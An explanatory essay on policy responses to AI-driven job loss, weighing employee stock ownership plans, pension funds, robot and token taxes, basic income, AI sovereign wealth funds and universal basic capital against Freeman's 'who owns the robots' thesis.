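Workers with no savings can't buy capital worth two years' pay, and the ESOP is meant to solve this problem. In an essay for the conservative think tank American Compass, Jack Moriarty starts from Freeman's thesis and explains how the financing works. Suppose a founder who wants to retire sells a company to an ESOP trust for $10 million. The trust borrows the money, partly from banks and often partly from the founder, and the company repays the loan out of its earnings. As the debt shrinks, the trust credits shares to the employees, who pay nothing from their own savings. Each employee's allocation usually depends on salary and years of service.

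The founder still receives the full price, and the company repays the loan with money it could have used for wages, machines or dividends. Taxpayers also contribute, because an owner who sells at least 30% of a private company to an ESOP can postpone capital gains tax, perhaps indefinitely, and one common type of US company pays no federal income tax if an ESOP owns all of it. Workers gain if the company earns more than the loan costs, which is likely in a sound business but not certain.

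When employees leave, the company has to buy back their shares. Workers who lose their jobs to a robot therefore get cash, which they can invest elsewhere, but they no longer own part of the firm or receive income from the robot. Freeman's thought experiment, by contrast, assumes the worker still owns the robot after leaving the job.

People without jobs get no shares, and neither do government workers, because governments have no shares to give. Low-paid workers get few. In the 2016 data that Kruse and colleagues analysed, only 4.5% of families in the lowest quarter by income owned employer stock, compared with 27.3% in the highest quarter.

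### When the firm rents its robots

Freeman's argument is simplest when the employer owns the machines, but many firms rent AI from a developer. Paolo Natali's July 2026 New Republic article, *Who Should Own the Robots?*, describes an Ohio contractor whose database work has been replaced by a software subscription and paralegals whose document review is now done by AI.

Suppose a law firm replaces a $60,000 paralegal with a $10,000 subscription. If the paralegal owned part of the firm, they would get some of the $50,000 saving. But competing firms can rent the same software and cut their fees, and most of the saving then goes to clients. The developer collects its $10,000 either way, and a share in the law firm gives the paralegal no claim on that money. The paralegal would need shares in the developer to own the robot in Freeman's sense.

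Natali argues that displaced workers should own the capital that replaced them, because payments can replace their wages but not the identity their work gave them. He also expects them to struggle to organise, because office workers seldom think of themselves as labour until they lose their jobs, and by then they no longer share a workplace in which to form a union. Employee ownership also depends on having an employer, so Natali's aim requires a way to give people shares in companies where they have never worked.

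### Coverage in 2026

Freeman wrote in 2018 that ESOPs had stabilised at about a tenth of private-sector jobs. They have grown slowly since. The main count comes from the National Center for Employee Ownership, a US membership organisation. Its *Employee Ownership by the Numbers* (2026) reports 11.0 million active ESOP participants in 2023, the latest year with data, up from 10.8 million in 2015. Kurtulus and colleagues put coverage at 8.3% of the private workforce in 2022, up from 7.2% in 1999. The total is higher when other plans are included. Blasi and Kruse estimate in *What We Know from Recent Research* (2025) that about 18% of US employees had some stake in their firm in 2022.

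ESOPs held $2.06 trillion in 2023, but only $398 billion of that was employer stock. The rest was in other investments, mostly in the plans of large public companies. The difference between public and private companies is substantial:

| ESOPs in 2023 | Active participants | Employer stock | Average per participant, including former employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public companies | 8.9 million | $159 billion | about $13,000 |
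| Private companies | 2.1 million | $239 billion | about $83,000 |

For someone on $50,000 a year, $83,000 is about 20 months' pay, which is close to the stake that would offset a 10% pay cut. So ESOPs can build holdings of a useful size. But they do this for only about 2 million current workers, and two-thirds of the assets in these private-company plans are shares in the employer. Most of these workers would need large savings elsewhere to stay within the 15% limit. The $83,000 is also an average, and holdings differ widely between long-serving employees and recent recruits.

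New plans are too few to change this quickly. The 309 ESOPs that NCEO counted as new in 2023 added about 57,000 active participants. At that rate, even if no plans closed, extending ESOPs to another tenth of the private workforce would take more than 200 years.

Moriarty blames a lack of private finance and burdensome regulation. In an American Compass article written after a July 2025 Senate hearing on employee ownership, he supports the American Ownership and Resilience Act, a bipartisan bill then before Congress. The bill would set up an investment facility in the Commerce Department to help finance sales of companies to their workers. Moriarty sees an opportunity because half of small and medium-sized US manufacturers have an owner over 55, and many will sell in the next decade. The bill could make ESOPs more common among such firms, but it would not give their workers shares in the companies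 that develop AI.

### Do employee-owned firms automate differently?

Workers might resist robots less if they shared in the profits. Moriarty quotes a manager at an employee-owned manufacturer who says its worker-owners love robots because robots "don't take any profit-sharing." The remark also suggests a possible conflict. Each worker gets a larger share of the profits when fewer people divide them, so employee owners might welcome machines that replace colleagues who leave.

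In *Corporate Governance, Ownership, and the Introduction of New Technology*, Adrianto and Ben-Ner used job advertisements to compare robot and AI use across about 370,000 US manufacturing plants from 2010 to 2022. They counted a plant as using either technology once its advertisements for production jobs mentioned it often enough. By this measure, about 2% of plants in ESOP firms used robots by the end of 2022, compared with 0.5% of other plants. After adjusting for industry, location, size, stock-market listing and whether the plant already used AI, the odds of using robots were still about twice as high for plants in ESOP firms. ESOP firms also adopted robots sooner. The difference in AI use was no longer statistically significant after similar adjustments, although firms that introduced an ESOP became slightly more likely to adopt AI in the next few years.

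The measure itself could explain part of the gap. Plants in ESOP firms posted about four times as many advertisements as the other plants, which gave them more chances to mention a robot. Adrianto and Ben-Ner adjust for the number of advertisements in a plant's first year, but this may not fully remove the problem.

They also found that job advertisements increased more after automation in ESOP plants than in conventional ones, by about 80 per plant for robots and 87 for AI. Advertisements are a sign of hiring, but they may only be for replacing workers who left. Adrianto and Ben-Ner had headcounts for just 36 ESOP plants that adopted robots. Compared with ESOP plants that did not, these lost about 25 workers on an average of 641, a change well within the margin of error. The 40 plants that adopted AI gained about 237 workers on an average of 788, but the gain was not statistically significant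 in percentage terms. The study gives reason to think that employee owners accept robots, but it does not establish that they protect jobs after robots are adopted.

### Pension funds and Sweden's wage-earner funds

Workers can avoid much of the risk of having too much money in one company by owning shares in many companies through a pension fund. The management writer Peter Drucker thought this was already transforming American capitalism. In 1976 he estimated that workers owned about 35% of US company shares through their pensions, and predicted they would own at least half by 1985. Freeman reports that the figure levelled off just above 35%. Individual retirement accounts grew at the expense of the traditional pensions that Drucker expected to spread, and a few Wall Street firms came to control the private pension business.

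Barenberg, writing for the labour-law blog OnLabor, puts US union members' pension funds at roughly $8 trillion. The law obliges trustees to focus on returns, so this money gives workers little say over how companies treat their staff. It also pays out in old age, which does not help a 45-year-old whose wages have just fallen. Freeman raises the same objection to Sweden's compulsory pension accounts, although he considers them a success in spreading ownership. Workers there must put 2.5% of their pay into investment funds, on top of the ordinary public pension.

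Sweden also tried a much more ambitious plan. In the 1970s the trade-union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue new voting shares each year, worth 20% of their profits, to funds that workers would run through their unions. Existing shareholders would bear the cost, because each new share would reduce their stake in the company. A company whose annual profits equalled 10% of its value would issue about 2% more shares a year, and the fund would own half the company after about 35 years. At twice that profit rate it would take 18 years. Workers would need no savings, and each fund would hold shares across a whole industry.

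The Swedish union confederation adopted the plan in 1976, but employers fought it. A weaker version ran from 1984 until 1992, when a Conservative-led government elected in 1991 began to wind it up. By then, according to Barenberg, the funds had acquired 7% of the Swedish stock market. Meidner had found a way to pay for worker ownership on a large scale, but it depended on continued political support.

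## Robot taxes, basic income and public funds

Freeman preferred ownership to redistribution partly because he thought unions were too weak, and public budgets too stretched, to move much money to workers. In 2018 he also cited polls. Gallup had found in 2017 that 48% of Americans supported and 52% opposed a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, as a way to help people who lose their jobs to AI. Employee ownership was much more popular. In a 2016 poll, its supporters outnumbered its opponents by 72 percentage points among Democrats and 39 among Republicans.

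Freeman admitted that differences in wording and sampling made the comparison loose. The ownership question mentioned workers sharing in a company's success but not the risk that it might fail. A four-point margin is also a weak reason to reject a policy.

The political debate has shifted a lot since then. In June 2026 President Trump said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public (Euronews, 2026). Vice President Vance said that Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies but prefers "pre-distribution" to cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. In Britain, King's College London found in May 2026 that 65% of the public expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% expected everyone to share them fairly. That poll measures distrust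 about how the gains will be shared, not whether a narrow majority of Americans still opposes UBI.

Most of the new proposals cover citizens in general, whereas Freeman began with employees. Giving shares to citizens would also reach people without jobs and people whose employers rent AI rather than own it.

### Taxing robots

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, suggested in a 2017 interview that governments should tax a robot about as heavily as the worker it replaces. Across the OECD, taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026). When a machine replaces a worker who costs $50,000 a year, the government therefore loses roughly $17,000 a year in tax. It recovers some of this by taxing the owner's profits, but usually at a lower rate.

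A robot tax can also protect wages. The machine in the earlier example cost $30,000 a year to own, so nobody competing with it could earn more than $30,000. A tax of $5,000 a year on each machine would raise that ceiling to $35,000, but customers would pay higher prices.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) make the best-known case for a temporary tax on robots. In their model, governments should tax robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer switch occupations, are still in the workforce. Once those workers retire, the best rate is zero, because younger people will have chosen other jobs and the tax would only make production more expensive.

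A robot tax law has to define a robot. Freeman's definition includes search engines, and a tax that broad would fall on almost every office. A tax on physical machines alone would miss software subscriptions that replace paralegals. Several proposals from 2026 therefore target the use of AI. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token, the small unit of text by which AI companies bill their customers.

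Wossnig sets out Dave Friedman's objections to a tax on tokens. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. Prices per token have also fallen about two-hundredfold a year. At that rate, if a million tokens cost $10 and carry a fixed tax of $1, a year later they would cost 5 cents and the tax would be 20 times the price. Charging a percentage of the bill avoids this problem, and Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo has proposed a 10% surcharge. But if the tax applies only to domestic AI companies, customers can still switch to foreign ones.

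### What to tax when wages shrink

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how governments could raise money if labour income largely disappeared. They distinguish the normal return on an investment, which is the minimum an investor would accept, from rents, which are anything above that. If an investor would build a machine for a 10% return and it earns 25%, the government can tax away the extra 15 points without discouraging the investment, but taxing the first 10 would lead investors to build fewer machines. In practice, it is hard to tell rents from rewards for taking risks.

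As long as people still buy most of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption. A constant consumption tax falls on wages and existing wealth without reducing the reward for saving. A household would pay tax on a robot cleaning service, but a factory would pay none on its robots, which is nearly the reverse of what Gates proposed. Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxing machines could steer inventors towards technology that makes workers more productive, as Brynjolfsson wants, but only while labour is still worth something.

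Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest nearly everything they produce. There would be too little human consumption to tax, so governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. They compare this to harvesting from a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. With fast growth and people less willing to postpone consumption, it rises to about 11%. Both figures depend on the strong assumption that a government could still collect taxes from machines that owned the whole economy.

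### When the owners are abroad

Most countries will import their AI. Wossnig simulates a British economy in which robots work in local factories while the AI models belong to a foreign company. British firms pay that company a licence fee, which they deduct from their taxable profits. In the simulation, the fee exceeds the cost of providing the service by about 13% of national output a year.

| Policy in Wossnig's simulation | Revenue, % of output | Foreign-owned share of UK capital |
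|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

The robot tax is easy to collect because a factory robot can't leave the country. But competition between robot owners holds down the taxed income, and most of the lasting profit comes from the AI fee, which goes untaxed to the foreign company. The company uses these fees to buy British assets, which is why its share of the capital stock ends up so high.

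Wossnig assumes the fee is a quarter of the value added in cognitive work, although the leading AI companies were still making losses. The taxes rank the same at other fee sizes. The ownership column is less reliable, because the foreign company in the main simulation can spend its British income only on British assets. If it also bought British exports, less of Britain's capital would pass into foreign ownership. Tax treaties usually cap levies on such fees well below 30%.

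In a country that is home to the AI companies, the profits stay there but go to people who already own capital. The government can tax these owners through an ordinary wealth tax.

### Basic income

Raising the money does not settle how to use it. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the main options by how much control over capital they give people. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI and robotics that can do practically all human work. Voluntary giving by robot owners gives people the least control, followed by universal basic income and then state-owned investment funds. Capital that people hold in their own names gives them the most.

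UBI is simple, since nobody has to work out which machine replaced which worker, but it is expensive. Paying $1,000 a month to about 340 million Americans would cost roughly $4.1 trillion a year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested funding a UBI through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax (Fortune, 2026).

Such taxes may raise too little at first. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which one company controls AI. Early on, the company's profits grow more slowly than displaced workers' losses, so even a tax on all of its profits would not fully compensate the workers. To compensate them fully, the government would also have to tax the people who build AI, whose pay rises faster than the economy. Later, the profits become large enough to cover the losses on their own.

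One of the largest American trials of cash payments gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly funded it. Vivalt and colleagues, who ran the study, found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. Excluding the payments, their income was also $1,500 to $2,000 a year lower, depending on the estimate. With the payments included, they were still about $10,000 a year better off. The trial can't show how permanent payments to everyone would affect wages or prices.

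Simpson, who shares Freeman's interest in ownership, argues in *Who owns the robots?* that UBI would let everyone benefit from the economy without giving them any say in how it runs. Wossnig's simulation partly supports this. With no government, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63. An income tax that pays for a UBI lowers it only to 0.58, while an annual wealth tax of 2% lowers it to about 0.15. The wealth tax result is optimistic, because the state takes part of the tax in shares and the model leaves out any fall in their price.

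Trammell and Ho give several reasons why a government might buy capital for people rather than leave them to buy shares with their payments. Some people would save too little because they grew up expecting to live on wages. Large investors also have access to private companies that small savers don't. And if concentrated ownership endangers everyone, each person who buys shares also protects others, so people left to themselves will buy too few.

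### Funds that own shares for everyone

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned fund that invests public money. When Freeman called for such funds in 2018, his main example was Alaska. The state puts part of its oil revenue into a permanent fund, which pays every resident, including children, an equal annual dividend. The dividend has ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,269 in 2008. Jones and Marinescu found that it had no effect on total employment, although more people worked part-time. This is encouraging, but a payment of one or two thousand dollars a year is too small to show how people would respond to one they could live on.

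Norway's fund is much larger, at more than $390,000 per citizen (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). It mostly pays for public services.

Alaska and Norway could fill their funds because the public already owned the oil. AI companies belong to private investors, so a government needs another way to get shares in them. Freeman suggested charging for the scientific knowledge that public research had produced. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, starts from a similar idea in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, arguing that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge and that humanity should therefore share the wealth.

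The bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. It would cover companies with $200 million in annual AI sales, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, and firms with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone more than $1,000. The bill would transfer half of each company at once, whereas Rudolf Meidner's Swedish plan would have taken decades to acquire that share of a typical company.

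Even so, $1,000 is only a twentieth of the yearly pay that the displaced worker in the earlier example loses. The fund would have to become many times larger before it could replace wages.

The AI companies have made gentler proposals. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) includes a public wealth fund for every citizen. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* gives a rationale close to Freeman's, that as labour loses value, wealth will go mostly to those who "own the robots". OpenAI later suggested that it and other large AI companies might each give the government 5% of their shares, although one news outlet has reported that Altman privately rejected the idea. The economic framework Anthropic published alongside its *Policy on the AI Exponential* reserves permanent support for its most severe scenario of job losses, with options including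 UBI, sovereign wealth models and equity-sharing.

In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes in *A Piece of the Machine* a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help a private company. The state has bargaining power because data centres need electricity and some firms face a wait until 2033 for a grid connection. But in Wossnig's simulation it makes little long-term difference whether the servers are in Britain, because most of the profit goes to whoever owns the model. A fund that held stakes only in data centres would therefore miss most of the profit.

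### Objections to a state shareholder

The blogger Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that the fund Sanders wants cannot both pay out 5% a year and keep its votes. Technology companies pay very small dividends because they reinvest their profits, so the fund would have to sell shares and would lose the votes attached to them. This is true, but it would happen slowly. A fund that started with half of the companies and sold 5% of its shares every year would still own a quarter of them after 13 years. Cameron's point about valuations is harder to answer, because the companies would probably be worth less once the government had taken half of them with the stated aim of being able to slow them down.

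Zuckerman worries that a fund would protect AI companies from regulation and competition, because a government that depends partly on their profits has a reason to keep those profits high. He also notes economists' warning that, because the United States runs a deficit, a fund would have to borrow to buy shares. Sanders's plan avoids this borrowing by taking the shares as a tax, but the government would still have a conflict of interest.

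A fund that holds only AI companies also looks badly diversified, but Korinek and Lockwood see an advantage in this. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but people still have their wages. If AI replaces most workers, the shares should rise just as wages and income tax receipts fall, a protection that shares in an ordinary employer don't offer.

### Capital in people's own names

Universal basic capital would give everyone income-producing assets, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies. Trammell and Ho rank it above a state fund because people would vote their own shares and receive dividends wherever the company moved, without going through the government. They add that the ranking is not strict, because millions of small shareholders may find it hard to act together, and a democratic fund with a large block of votes could have more influence over a company.

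The United States has taken a small step in this direction. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born between 2025 and 2028. At a 5% return, that would grow to about $2,400 by age 18, which would then earn $120 a year at the same rate. For basic capital to produce an income comparable to a wage, the deposits would have to be far larger or grow for many decades.

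If people could sell their shares, they might spend the money and end up with nothing, so most designs would restrict sales. Restrictions protect the owner's future income, but they make the shares less like property and more like a state pension.

### Whether ownership would still bring power

Freeman's slogan is that whoever owns the robots "rules the world", which is a claim about power as well as income. There is a good argument that capital will bring more power after AGI than it does now. Money easily buys buildings and machines, but it often can't hire exceptional people, who are hard to identify and may care more about their work than their pay. If AI could do these people's work, anyone with enough money could run as many copies of it as they needed, while everyone else would lose the ability to go on strike.

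Trammell and Ho extend this to democracy. Industrial economies needed healthy, educated workers who lived close together in cities, and these conditions helped them organise and demand the vote. A government that no longer needed its citizens' labour might stop listening to them, and a UBI would then depend on the government keeping its promise. Trammell and Ho even imagine "kill switches" that would let citizens shut down machines they owned, much as workers now withdraw their labour, though they recognise how dangerous this could be for essential infrastructure.

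They also think the gloomy view may be too fatalistic. Rich countries have for generations supported large numbers of people whose work the market values little, above all the elderly. Voters and courts have power as well as shareholders. If Congress can pass a law that takes half the stock of the country's largest AI companies, the owners of those companies do not have complete control.

Legal title is only as secure as the government that enforces it. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed half of that year's dividend to reduce a budget deficit, and residents' claim to the fund did not prevent the cut. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take, but they would be no safer than a UBI if the owners of AI became strong enough to ignore the courts.
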